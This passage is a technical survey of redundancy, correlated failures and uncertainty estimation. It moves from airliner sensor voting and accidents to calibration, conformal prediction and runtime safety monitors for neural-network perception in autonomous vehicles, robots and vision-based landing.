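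IEC 61511, the international standard for these safety systems, also requires designers to keep the shutdown system sufficiently independent of the system that controls the plant. If a level sensor in a tank sticks at a low reading, the control system keeps filling the tank, and a shutdown system that reads the same sensor won't stop it. If each sensor has a 1% chance of failing this way, protection is lost in 1 in 100 cases with a shared sensor and 1 in 10,000 with two independent ones. Plants therefore often have separate sensors, computers and valves for shutdown.

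### Failures with a common cause

The 3 in 10,000 for two-out-of-three voting comes from adding the probability that exactly two sensors fail to the probability that all three do. With $p = 0.01$,

$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3 = 0.000298.$$

The calculation assumes that one failure makes another no more likely. But three identical sensors may freeze in the same weather, or the same technician may calibrate them all wrongly. In a common-cause failure, one event disables or misleads several redundant parts together. A simple model assumes that a share $\beta$ of each sensor's failures affects all three. The rest are independent, with probability $q = (1-\beta)p$ per sensor. The vote then fails with a probability of about

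$$\beta p + 3q^2(1-q) + q^3.$$

If one failure in twenty has a shared cause ($\beta = 0.05$), shared failures contribute 5 in 10,000 and independent ones 2.7 in 10,000, for a total of about 8 in 10,000. The vote is then more than twice as likely to fail as it would be if all sensor failures were independent.

Adding sensors doesn't solve this, because every sensor still fails when the shared cause occurs. With a three-out-of-five vote, the failure probability would drop to 0.1 in 10,000 if all failures were independent, but with the 5% share it drops only to 5.1 in 10,000. Reducing $\beta$ requires differences between the sensors, such as separate designs, locations or maintenance schedules.

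### How an Airbus gives up its protections

Unlike an industrial plant, which can usually stop, an airliner in cruise must keep flying when its sensors disagree, so Airbus aircraft reduce what the computers do with the data. On an Airbus A330, the pilot's sidestick sends electrical signals to computers, which move the control surfaces according to a set of rules called a control law. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French accident investigation authority, BEA, describes three main laws.

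| Control law | What the sidestick commands | Protections |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Load factor (how many g the aircraft pulls) and rate of roll | Limits on pitch and bank, load factor, speed and angle of attack |
| Alternate | Load factor. Roll control is as in normal law or, in the version called "alternate 2", directly through the surfaces | The load-factor limit remains, but the angle-of-attack limit is replaced by a stall warning |
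| Direct | The position of the control surfaces | None, apart from the stall warning |

The angle of attack is the angle at which the air meets the wing. If it gets too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. Normal law is the only control law that prevents a stall even if the pilot holds the stick fully back.

The computers normally use the median of three airspeeds. If one deviates too far, they reject it and average the other two. If those two then diverge, the computers reject both and switch to alternate 2, because they have no way to determine which is right and a protection acting on a false speed could endanger the aircraft. They also switch to alternate 2 if the chosen speed falls by more than 30 knots in one second. This check compares the speed with its recent values, so it can catch a fault that affects all three sensors equally.

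### One wrong sensor

The Boeing 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS, a function that pushes the nose down when the angle seems too high, used only one at a time. Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* quotes the Indonesian investigators' final report, which lists the reliance on a single sensor among nine contributing factors, along with others in maintenance and crew performance. The sensor on the Lion Air aircraft was miscalibrated and nobody had noticed, according to AVweb's *Lion Air*, a summary of the same findings.

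The aircraft can fly without MCAS, so a disagreement between the two sensors would have been enough reason to switch it off, even though comparing them would not have shown which was right. Boeing's revised software now switches MCAS off when the sensors disagree. Two sensors are enough for a function that can safely stop, but a function that must continue after a fault needs at least three, or some other way of identifying the faulty sensor.

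Qantas flight 72, an A330 with three angle-of-attack sensors, was cruising at 37,000 feet on 7 October 2008 when one of its three air data units began to send short spikes of false values. The false data made the aircraft pitch down despite the redundant sensors. *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), states that at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured.

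For angle of attack, Airbus had deliberately avoided the median. Sensor 1 is on the left of the fuselage and sensors 2 and 3 are close together on the right. When the aircraft slips sideways, both sensors on the right can be wrong in the same way and outvote the correct one. The computers therefore used the average of sensors 1 and 2, and checked each against the median of all three. According to ATSB, the checks failed in the following way:

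1. Sensor 1's value jumped to 50.6 degrees. Because this was far from the median, the computers ignored the current readings and held the last good value, 2.3 degrees, for 1.2 seconds.
2. The spike ended in under a second, too soon for the computers to reject the unit for the rest of the flight.
3. When the 1.2 seconds were over, the computers accepted the next average without comparing it with the median. At that moment sensor 1 was in another spike, so the average of 50.6 and 2.3 gave an angle of about 26 degrees.
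4. Two functions that prevent excessive angles of attack responded by moving the elevators 10 degrees in the nose-down direction. For about 1.8 seconds, the pilot's stick had no influence on pitch.

The median reading would have stayed close to 2.3 degrees throughout. Airbus had added logic to protect the aircraft against two sensors sharing an error, but that logic could fail in rare cases when a single unit was faulty. This was the only known failure of that kind in over 28 million flight hours, and Airbus then redesigned the algorithm.

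The redundant computers didn't help either. Different teams wrote the software for each flight control computer's command and monitoring channels, but they worked from the same specification, so both channels accepted the second spike. The channels noticed a discrepancy only because they sampled the data at slightly different times, and control passed to another computer that ran the same algorithm. Less than three minutes later, that computer also commanded a pitch-down. This time the accumulated faults caused a reversion to alternate law. The reversion removed one of the two functions, a protection that was acting on false data, and made the aircraft safer by limiting the elevator movement to about 6 degrees.

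### Two wrong sensors that agree

The ATSB notes that Airbus had considered what would happen if two angle-of-attack values on an A330 or A340 deviated together. The computers would then reject the remaining, correct value. Airbus judged such a simultaneous failure "extremely improbable", which in certification means less than once in a billion flight hours.

The chance that two redundant sensors fail together depends heavily on whether their failures are independent. Suppose each sensor fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, two particular sensors fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours, well within a requirement of once in a billion. But if one failure in a hundred affects both, they fail together about once in 10 million hours, a hundred times too often.

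Seven weeks after the Qantas flight, two sensors did fail together on a different Airbus type, an A320. XL Airways flight 888T was a check of the aircraft's systems before the airline returned it to its owner. David and Sartorius (2011) explain in *Hands across the sea* that workers had rinsed the aircraft three days earlier without covering the angle-of-attack sensors. Water got into two of the three sensors and froze during the cruise, leaving them stuck at matching values.

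The crew then tested the stall protections at about 4,000 feet by letting the aircraft slow down. The protection they were waiting for could no longer work, because the frozen sensors showed the same low angle of attack at any speed. The stall warning did sound, which shows that the third sensor was working. BEA explains that on the A330 this warning responds to the highest valid angle of attack. That amounts to a one-out-of-three vote, so two sensors stuck at a low reading can't suppress the warning as long as the third remains valid.

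The captain added thrust and lowered the nose, but the aircraft soon went from normal law straight to direct law. A passage quoted in an exchange between CONF iture and vilas (2015) on the PPRuNe forum attributes this to a growing difference between two airspeeds during the stall, after which the computers rejected all three air data units. While the aircraft was slowing, its automatic trim had moved the horizontal stabiliser fully nose-up. In direct law the trim no longer adjusts itself, and the captain didn't adjust it by hand. The nose rose beyond 50 degrees, the crew lost control, and the aircraft crashed into the sea. All seven people on board died, according to BEA's *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation*.

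Two of the three sensors froze again in 2014, on an A321 near Pamplona. Aviation Safety Network's *Occurrence # 171411* reports that the stuck sensors showed 4.5 degrees, when the limit at that Mach number was 4.2. The stall protection therefore lowered the nose of an aircraft that was flying normally. The computers disregarded the correct sensor because the other two agreed. The pilots had to keep the stick two-thirds of the way back to hold level flight, according to *A321, en-route, near Pamplona Spain, 2014*. They eventually turned off one of the two affected air data units, which forced the aircraft into alternate law and removed the false protection. EASA, the European regulator, later issued the directive *Angle of Attack Sensors*, which required airlines to replace sensors across the A320 family.

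The vote alone could not have revealed the error, because two sensors agreed and one did not, which also happens when a single sensor fails. The crew had other evidence, such as the aircraft's attitude and speed. A computer can use such evidence too, for example by checking whether the measured angle of attack changes when the aircraft slows down.

### Losing the airspeed

On 1 June 2009, ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, which measure airspeed from the pressure of the oncoming air, on Air France flight 447, an A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. BEA explains that crystals can build up inside a probe faster than its heater melts them, usually for a minute or two. Having three probes offered little protection because they were all flying through the same cloud. But they didn't ice up identically, so their speed readings disagreed and the computers detected that the data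 were unreliable.

The autopilot and then the autothrust disconnected, and the aircraft reverted to alternate law. The speed on the left display fell from about 275 to 60 knots and was wrong for 29 seconds. The pilot flying pulled the nose up to 11 degrees within ten seconds, and the aircraft climbed from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet while losing speed. The crew never connected the loss of airspeed readings with the procedure for it, and never recognised the stall that followed. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

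Another validity check made the stall harder to recognise. The angle-of-attack sensors need enough airflow, so the computers treat their values as invalid when all three measured speeds are below 60 knots, which prevents false stall warnings. But the stall was so deep that the measured speeds fell below this limit, and the warning stopped after 54 seconds even though the angle of attack was above 40 degrees. When the pilot later pushed the nose down, which is the right response to a stall, the speeds became valid and the warning started again.

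On this flight, the vote correctly detected unreliable data and stopped the computers from acting on them. The aircraft was still controllable, and the left airspeed reading soon recovered. The failure was in the fallback, which depended on two surprised pilots flying by hand at high altitude, without the protection that would normally have prevented a stall.

Reversions don't usually end this way. *A Sensor Failure Stripped an A320’s Stall Protection* (2026), a post on MiGFlug's company blog, describes a British Airways flight that reverted to alternate law on 6 July 2026 after an air data failure. The crew received two stall warnings and landed safely. The British investigation is still open.

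### Agreement between neural networks

A car maker could try the same approach with learned components by training three networks to detect pedestrians and taking a majority vote. Researchers are already studying such "N-version" systems, in which several separately developed versions do the same task. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) gives some votes more weight than others for safety, and *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026) deals with networks that locate objects in images. How much the networks disagree can also serve as an uncertainty estimate.

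The idea comes from conventional software, where it had a well-known setback. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 programs that programmers had written independently from one specification, and found that they failed together far more often than independence predicts. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on using generative models to build and test software, recalls the explanation by Eckhardt and Lee that some inputs are hard for everyone. Let $\theta(x)$ be the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on input $x$. Even if two versions fail independently on each particular input, the probability that both fail on a random input is

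$$E[\theta^2] = E[\theta]^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\theta).$$

The first term on the right is the value under independence. The second is the variance in difficulty across inputs, which is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose each of three networks misses 1% of pedestrians, all of them among the 2% who are hard to see, and each network independently misses half of that group. A two-out-of-three vote would then miss 100 pedestrians in 10,000, the same as a single network. If the misses were independent across all pedestrians, the vote would miss only 3 in 10,000. If the hard cases were rarer but each network missed 80% of them, the vote would miss 90% of them, which is worse than a single network. Braking when any one network reports a pedestrian would reduce the misses in the original example to 25 in 10,000 but cause more false alarms.

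Most of the recent measurements of correlated errors come from language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often pairs of models give the same answer when both are wrong. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors, so improving each model may make a vote between them less useful than their individual scores suggest.

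In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote could not identify which model was right. The vote presumably did worse than the best model partly because weaker models counted equally, but the models' errors would have hurt it much less if they had been independent.

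For numerical estimates, the cost of correlation is easy to calculate. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of three language models on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. If $n$ estimates have equally large errors with correlation $\rho$, their average is as good as that of

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

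independent estimates. For the three models this comes to 1.2, and for three people with a correlation of 0.2 it comes to 2.1.

These figures don't transfer directly to networks that detect pedestrians, and the correlation between two such networks has to be measured on the inputs that matter. But the mechanism is the same, because networks trained on similar recordings will tend to fail on the same rare scenes, such as a person in dark clothes in heavy rain. Disagreement between them is still a useful alarm, because at least one must be wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that both are right than it seems. In the example with the hard pedestrians, a second network that misses half of what the first one misses halves the risk, whereas an independent one would cut it by a factor of 100.

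For two channels $A$ and $B$ of different kinds, the probability that both fail is

$$E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \operatorname{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B),$$

so what matters is whether they find the same inputs hard. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* uses this covariance to argue for checkers trained by different processes, on different data and towards different objectives. In a car, a radar paired with a camera has a better chance of low covariance than a second camera network, since darkness affects the camera but not the radar. It would still have to be tested, because a small pedestrian beside a large metal barrier may be hard for both.

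## Uncertainty estimates from neural networks

Engineers have well-studied noise models for satellite signals, but not for a neural network that detects pedestrians in camera images. The network's output depends on millions of numbers, called weights, that are set during training, and nobody can tell from the weights how wrong a particular output is likely to be. An uncertainty estimate therefore has to come from the network's own calculations, a comparison of the input with its training data, or a record of its past errors.

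### Confidence scores and predicted variance

A classifier computes a score $z_k$ for each class $k$ and converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

This conversion is the softmax function, and the largest $p_k$ serves as the network's confidence. With a score of 4 for "pedestrian" and 1 for "shadow", the confidence in a pedestrian is 95%. The network already computes this value, so using it requires no extra computation. But the softmax only divides 100% among the classes the network was trained on. A mattress on the road could also produce scores of 4 and 1, and the confidence in a pedestrian would again be 95%, even though neither class fits.

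According to *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026), Guo and colleagues showed in 2017 that modern networks are often overconfident, and that temperature scaling corrects this well on familiar kinds of data. The method divides all scores by a constant $T$, which engineers choose so that confidence matches accuracy on examples kept out of training. With $T = 2$, the 95% in the example becomes 82%. The order of the classes stays the same, so the network still answers "pedestrian".

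For a numerical output, such as the distance to the car ahead, a network can produce both an estimate $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. If $y$ is the true distance, training minimises

$$\log \sigma + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

If the estimate is off by 2 metres, the penalty is 7.3 for a $\sigma$ of 0.5 metres, 1.2 for 2 metres and 2.1 for 8 metres, so training pushes $\sigma$ towards the size of the error. The network needs only one additional output. The predicted variance reflects the scatter in the training data, such as the lower accuracy of distances to faraway cars. On an unfamiliar input, however, the network extrapolates $\sigma$ just as it does $\mu$.

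### Dropout and ensembles

A Bayesian calculation takes into account that many different sets of weights $w$ would fit the training data $D$. It averages their predictions, weighting each set by its probability:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\,p(w \mid D)\,dw.$$

Where the data leave several answers open, the predictions differ. Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a large network, so engineers approximate it.

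In 2016, Gal and Ghahramani proposed a popular way to approximate a network's uncertainty using dropout, a training technique that switches off a random selection of the network's units at each step. Engineers normally disable dropout after training. If they leave it on and run the same image through the network 30 times, they get 30 slightly different answers, and the spread of those answers serves as the uncertainty estimate. This takes up to 30 times the computation, which is a problem for a car that must process many images per second.

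Lakshminarayanan and colleagues introduced deep ensembles in 2017. In this method, engineers train perhaps five networks from different random starting weights and compare their outputs. Five networks require about five times as much training, memory and computation as one.

The spread of an ensemble's answers makes it possible to separate noise from disagreement. Entropy measures how undecided a set of probabilities is:

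$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k.$$

For two classes it is 1 bit at 50/50 and 0 when one class has 100%. Let $p_1, \dots, p_M$ be the predictions of the $M$ members and $\bar p$ their average. Then

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m)}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m)}_{\text{disagreement}}.$$

*Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) uses the members' average entropy in this way, as the aleatoric part. For an ensemble with two members and the classes "pedestrian" and "shadow", the split looks like this:

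| Members' probabilities of a pedestrian | Total | Noise | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 90% and 50% | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| 99% and 1% | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 99% and 99% | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

When two networks in an ensemble give a class an average probability of 50%, both may have output about 50%, as for an ambiguous image, or one may have output nearly 100% and the other nearly 0%. In the second case, the training data did not determine how to classify such an image. A planner that slows down as total entropy rises would respond to both cases in the same way. If both networks give the same class 99%, total entropy is low even when that class is wrong, so correlated errors limit this method as they limit voting.

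The members of an ensemble also have to be different enough to disagree. BatchEnsemble saves memory by having its members share most of their weights. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) compared it with a single network, dropout and a deep ensemble on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The deep ensemble had the best accuracy and calibration, and was best at distinguishing the CIFAR-10 photographs from pictures of house numbers, which the networks had not seen in training. BatchEnsemble's members hardly disagreed in any of the tests, so their disagreement would have been useless for triggering a fallback.

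### Scores for unfamiliar inputs

Some methods ignore the network's answer and measure how much an input differs from the training data. One way is to take the list of numbers $f$ that an inner layer of the network computes for the image, and to compare it with the mean $m$ and covariance matrix $C$ of the same numbers over the training set:

$$d^2 = (f-m)^T C^{-1} (f-m).$$

Like the test statistic in RAIM, $d^2$ measures a deviation in units of ordinary scatter. It adds little computation.

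Another method uses a second network, an autoencoder, which compresses each image into a short code and then reconstructs the image from that code. An autoencoder trained on ordinary road scenes should reconstruct similar scenes well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large difference between the original and the reconstruction indicates an out-of-distribution input.

Both scores can differ widely from the actual risk of error. A billboard may look very unfamiliar without affecting pedestrian detection. Conversely, a distant pedestrian of 20 by 50 pixels covers only 0.05% of a full-HD image. Even if the autoencoder fails to reconstruct the pedestrian at all, the average error over the image may barely change.

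### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns past errors into a margin with a guarantee. For the distance to the car ahead, it works as follows:

1. Collect $n$ examples that played no part in training, and compute the network's error on each.
2. Sort the errors by size.
3. For a permitted error rate $\alpha$, use as the margin the error at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ in the sorted list, where the brackets mean rounding up.

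With 99 examples and an allowed error rate of 10%, the margin is the 90th smallest error. If that error is 3 metres, the true distance will be within 3 metres of the estimate at least 90% of the time. This is because the error on a new case from the same source is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors, and 90 of those ranks fall within the margin. The result holds whether or not the errors follow a normal distribution and however inaccurate the network is, though a very inaccurate network will have a wide margin. Engineers can use the same ranking to set an alarm threshold.

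Conformal prediction needs almost no computation while the system is running, but it needs a lot of data for small error rates. For a risk of 1 in 10 million, the list must contain at least 9,999,999 examples. With fewer, the required position lies beyond the end of the list, and the only valid margin is infinite. Satellite navigation reaches such small probabilities by assuming a shape for the tail of the error distribution, an assumption that conformal prediction does not make.

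### Calibration and sharpness

A probability estimate is calibrated if the stated and actual rates agree, so that 80% of the cases with a stated probability of 80% turn out as predicted. To measure this, researchers sort $n$ predictions into groups $B_j$ of similar confidence and calculate the expected calibration error (ECE):

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_j \frac{|B_j|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{actual rate in } B_j - \text{average stated rate in } B_j\bigr|.$$

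An ECE of 0.05 means that the stated and actual rates differ by 5 percentage points on average.

Calibration alone does not make an estimate useful. Suppose 2 in 100 images contain a pedestrian. A detector that gives a probability of 2% for every image has an ECE of zero, but it doesn't distinguish images with pedestrians from those without. Another detector gives 50% for 4 images in 100, half of which contain a pedestrian, and 0% for the rest. It is also perfectly calibrated, but it is sharper. Sharp estimates have probabilities close to 0% or 100% or, for numerical outputs, narrow intervals. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), reflects both calibration and sharpness, and lower is better. It is 0.0196 for the detector that always gives 2% and 0.0100 for the sharper one.

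A monitor with a threshold needs estimates that rank cases correctly. If a network is right 90% of the time when its confidence is 99%, and 70% of the time when its confidence is 95%, it is overconfident, but a threshold of 97% still separates the more accurate predictions from the less accurate ones. Researchers test the ranking with selective prediction, in which they remove the most uncertain cases and measure how much the error rate falls among the rest.

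### Why a good average can hide the dangerous cases

A network can have a low ECE overall and still be badly overconfident in rare conditions. Suppose it makes 10,000 detections, each with a stated confidence of 99%. Of these, 9,900 are in clear weather, and 99% of them are correct. The other 100 are on rainy nights, and only 60% of them are correct. Overall, 98.6% of the detections are correct, which gives an excellent ECE of 0.004, even though the error rate on rainy nights is 40% rather than the 1% implied by the stated confidence.

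Conformal prediction has the same weakness, because its guarantee holds only on average across all cases. If a tenth of cases are at night, a 90% interval could contain the true value 95% of the time by day and 45% of the time at night. Engineers can calibrate separately for night driving if they have thought of the category and have enough night-time examples, but they are least likely to meet these conditions for rare hazards.

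### Calibration under new conditions

When conditions change, past errors may no longer resemble future ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested this by adding clouds to satellite images that neural networks had to classify. For one pretrained network under moderately severe cloud, the ECE was 0.400. Temperature scaling, with the constant chosen on clean images, left it at 0.403. The clean images contained no information about how overconfident the network would be under cloud. Ensembles only partly reduced the calibration error. Replacing the output layer with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty typically grows away from the training examples, helped more, roughly halving the overconfidence under heavy cloud at similar accuracy.

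Deep ensembles have been the benchmark since 2019, when a large comparison by Ovadia and colleagues found that they stayed better calibrated under changed conditions than networks corrected after training. They are still far from reliable. On the most strongly corrupted photographs in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, the deep ensemble was right 57.5% of the time and had an expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) of 0.206. If it was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was about 78%.

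Better training can reduce the problem. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) reports a training method that gave a lower ECE than most alternatives at every level of corruption on two sets of photographs. However, researchers chose the types of corruption in advance, so the result does not bound the error in other conditions.

Distorted images still contain the information needed to classify them, but smoke or darkness may remove it. *Explicit Abstention Knobs* distinguishes these cases because a network that receives less evidence should become less confident, even if it is a perfect classifier. Testing a network on blurred photographs doesn't show whether its confidence will fall when evidence is missing.

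WAAS checks its bounds at surveyed ground stations, but a car on an unfamiliar road has no such reference for its cameras.

### From perception errors to bad decisions

An estimate of the perception error, even a correct one, isn't enough to determine whether the vehicle needs to react. A 10-metre error in the position of a parked car far behind the vehicle requires no reaction, while a half-metre error in the position of a cyclist alongside could be fatal.

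In *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, Cong and Luong (2026) measured how often better perception leads to better decisions. They ran the same object detector at low and high image resolution and passed the results to a simple braking controller, which reacts to objects in a corridor 2.4 metres wide. They penalised the controller for braking too little, braking unnecessarily and changing its command. Over 34,149 frames of recorded driving, the higher resolution changed the penalty in only 2,893 frames, and it made the decision worse in 47% of those. Across all their datasets and planners, that share ranged from 34% to 62%.

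In one frame, the higher resolution revealed a bus that the lower one had missed. The bus was outside the car's path, but the position calculated from the image put it inside, so the controller braked hard unnecessarily. In another frame, a newly detected bus was in the car's path, and the controller correctly slowed down. The effect also depended on the planner. In 40 of the 79 frames where the higher resolution affected both the braking controller and a learned planner, it helped one and harmed the other.

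Cong and Luong also tried using the low-resolution detector's uncertainty to choose which frames would benefit from a second look. In their main comparisons, this never beat choosing at random. They scored only single decisions, though, and it is unclear how well those scores predict results over a longer drive. In 70 simulated continuations that changed the result after eight seconds, the single-step score predicted the direction of the change 57% of the time, with a confidence interval of 41% to 73%.

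*Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2022) describes a monitor that checks predictions of where other road users will go. It calculates how an error in these predictions would affect the quality of the vehicle's own plan, and triggers only when the error is harmful.

### Predicting safety from camera images

A more direct approach is to train a network to predict whether the whole system will stay safe. In *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025) did this for vehicles whose controllers turn camera images directly into commands. Their monitor uses the most recent images to estimate the probability that the vehicle will be safe a given number of frames later. They tested it on a simulated racing car, a simulated cart that balances a pole, and small physical cars that had to stay in their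 lane.

Some versions of the monitor map the images straight to a probability. Others first forecast what the camera will see, or a compressed description of it, and then judge whether the forecast shows a safe situation. Mao and colleagues correct the resulting probabilities on separate data, then add a margin:

1. They sort held-out cases by the stated probability of safety and divide them into equally large groups.
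2. From each group they draw many random samples, and compare the average stated probability with the share of cases that were actually safe.
3. They use conformal prediction to find a margin that covers this difference at least 95% of the time.

On the test data, the margins covered the difference 96% of the time for the racing car and the cart, and 99% for the physical cars. The average margin was between 4 and 9 percentage points. The guarantee applies to the average over a group of similar predictions, so it doesn't bound the error of a single prediction.

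For the racing car, a simple network predicting 180 frames ahead had an ECE of 0.139 before the correction and 0.009 afterwards. But when the same type of network had to classify situations as safe or unsafe, it classified 54% of the unsafe ones as safe. The two results are compatible. If the true probability of safety is 60%, an estimate of 60% is perfectly calibrated, but a monitor that treats everything above 50% as safe will be wrong in 40% of such cases. A monitor with calibrated probabilities could instead trigger whenever the risk exceeds 10%, though this would cause more false alarms. Mao and colleagues likewise conclude that such uncertain systems should output a probability instead of a yes-or-no answer.

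Unfamiliar images caused a much larger failure. The part of the monitor that judges a single racing-car image called only 0.4% of unsafe situations safe on real images, but 52.8% on strongly distorted forecast images. Mao and colleagues then let the network adapt while running. For each image, the method creates several altered copies, for example by rotating it or changing its contrast, and adjusts the network's weights to make its predictions more consistent and more confident. This reduced the error on distorted forecasts to 7.1%. For the physical cars, the error was 2.7% on real images, 18.3% on distorted forecasts before adaptation and 9.2% after it.

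These distortions came from the monitor's own forecasting, so the test doesn't show how well the monitor would work on a new road. Mao and colleagues rely on the margins to widen in unfamiliar situations, but each group's margin comes from old data. If the network wrongly gives a new situation a 98% probability of safety, that situation gets the margin that was right for familiar cases at 98%. Adaptation is also risky for a monitor, because it rewards confidence without checking whether the prediction is correct.

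### Watching progress towards the goal

Darabi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *GroundControl*, monitor the robot's behaviour instead of its perception. They tested the method on 300 simulated navigation tasks, in which a model that processes both images and language steers a robot to an object described in words. The method tracks the distance to the goal and predicts the next value with a Kalman filter, a standard algorithm that combines predictions and measurements according to their uncertainties. If $\nu_t$ is the difference between the measured and predicted distance, and $S_t$ its expected variance, the filter's consistency test uses

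$$\frac{\nu_t^2}{S_t}.$$

Suppose the robot is expected to be 5.0 metres from the goal but has backed away to 5.5. Dividing the 0.5-metre difference by a standard deviation of 0.2 metres and squaring the result gives 6.25, which normal noise would exceed only about 1% of the time. The full score also includes the filter's uncertainty, the model's uncertainty about each action, the total progress, the directness of the route and the number of reversed movements.

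To evaluate the score, Darabi and colleagues ranked the tasks from least to most uncertain and measured the failure rate as they included more of them. They summarised the result as the excess over a perfect ranking, so zero is ideal. With GPT-4o steering, GroundControl averaged 0.002, compared with 0.19 for a score that measured how varied the robot's actions were, 0.28 for random ranking, and 0.40 for a conformal score that extrapolated the distance.

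The result is near-perfect partly because the score includes how much closer the robot ended up to the goal, and success means ending within 1 metre of it. Darabi and colleagues also calculated the score after each task was over, when a warning would come too late. They propose calculating it during the task, with the robot attempting a recovery above 0.35 and stopping above 0.65, but they have not tested recovery. Measuring progress would also miss some dangers, since a car can drive into floodwater while approaching its destination as planned.

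### Undetected or mishandled hazards

All these methods can fail when a network is wrong but highly confident, because high confidence doesn't trigger the monitor. The companies' recall filings for several robotaxi incidents in 2026 describe different kinds of failure, although the incidents look like examples of this problem. None of the three filings discussed here reports an uncertainty score, and all three leave the cause field blank, so readers can't tell from them how confident the software was.

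On 20 April, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". The Washington Times (2026) reported that the flood swept the car away, without injuries. The software had detected the hazard but slowed down when it should have stopped, so a better uncertainty estimate would have helped only together with a rule to stop for water that might be too deep. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. As an interim remedy, it restricted driving at times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads, a measure that doesn't depend on a car recognising the water.

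*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, covers two groups of incidents in freeway construction zones. In six events in Phoenix in April, cars failed to recognise signs closing a ramp and drove past them into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo attributes the Bay Area incidents to the cars wrongly giving priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone, so it is unclear whether the cars detected it.

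The remedy addresses both possibilities. Waymo improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority, and made the cars slow down when they detect they may be in one. It also improved its operations for identifying planned closures, which can protect a car that misses the sign.

Closed lanes remained a problem, and in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* Hogan reports another recall in November 2026 over closed freeway lanes and intersections where people direct traffic by hand. California had banned the cars from its freeways earlier that month, and Waymo then suspended freeway driving nationwide. In one incident, a car tried to pass a police vehicle that was holding back traffic across all lanes. The manoeuvre alone doesn't show whether the software failed to recognise the roadblock or recognised it and chose the wrong response.

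On 20 June, an empty Zoox robotaxi drove into heavy smoke at a fire scene that nobody had marked off with cones. The Next Web's *Amazon’s Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke* places the incident in Las Vegas. The car braked hard while trying to steer away, stopped, and later reversed under remote guidance. Zoox describes the defect in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) as software that "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke". That suggests the software failed to detect the smoke, although the hard braking suggests that the car detected some obstacle or danger after it had entered. The software already had some ability to detect smoke, which Zoox then improved. Zoox found no similar event in its records, so it had little field experience for estimating how often its software would miss such a scene.

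## Applying aviation's error bounds to neural-network vision

Surveyors have measured the positions of runway corners, so a landing aircraft's camera has known reference points that a car's cameras lack on an unfamiliar road. If a neural network finds the corners in an image, the system can use geometry to calculate the camera's position and orientation (its pose). Such a system could guide an aircraft when jamming makes GPS unusable.

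*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the corners agree with each other, much as RAIM does with satellites. *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (Beyer Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues, 2026) adds a protection level.

### From corners to a position

A point that lies a distance $X$ ahead of the camera and $Y$ to the side appears in the image at the horizontal coordinate

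$$u = F\,\frac{Y}{X},$$

where $F$ is the camera's focal length in pixels. The vertical coordinate follows the same rule, with height in place of $Y$.

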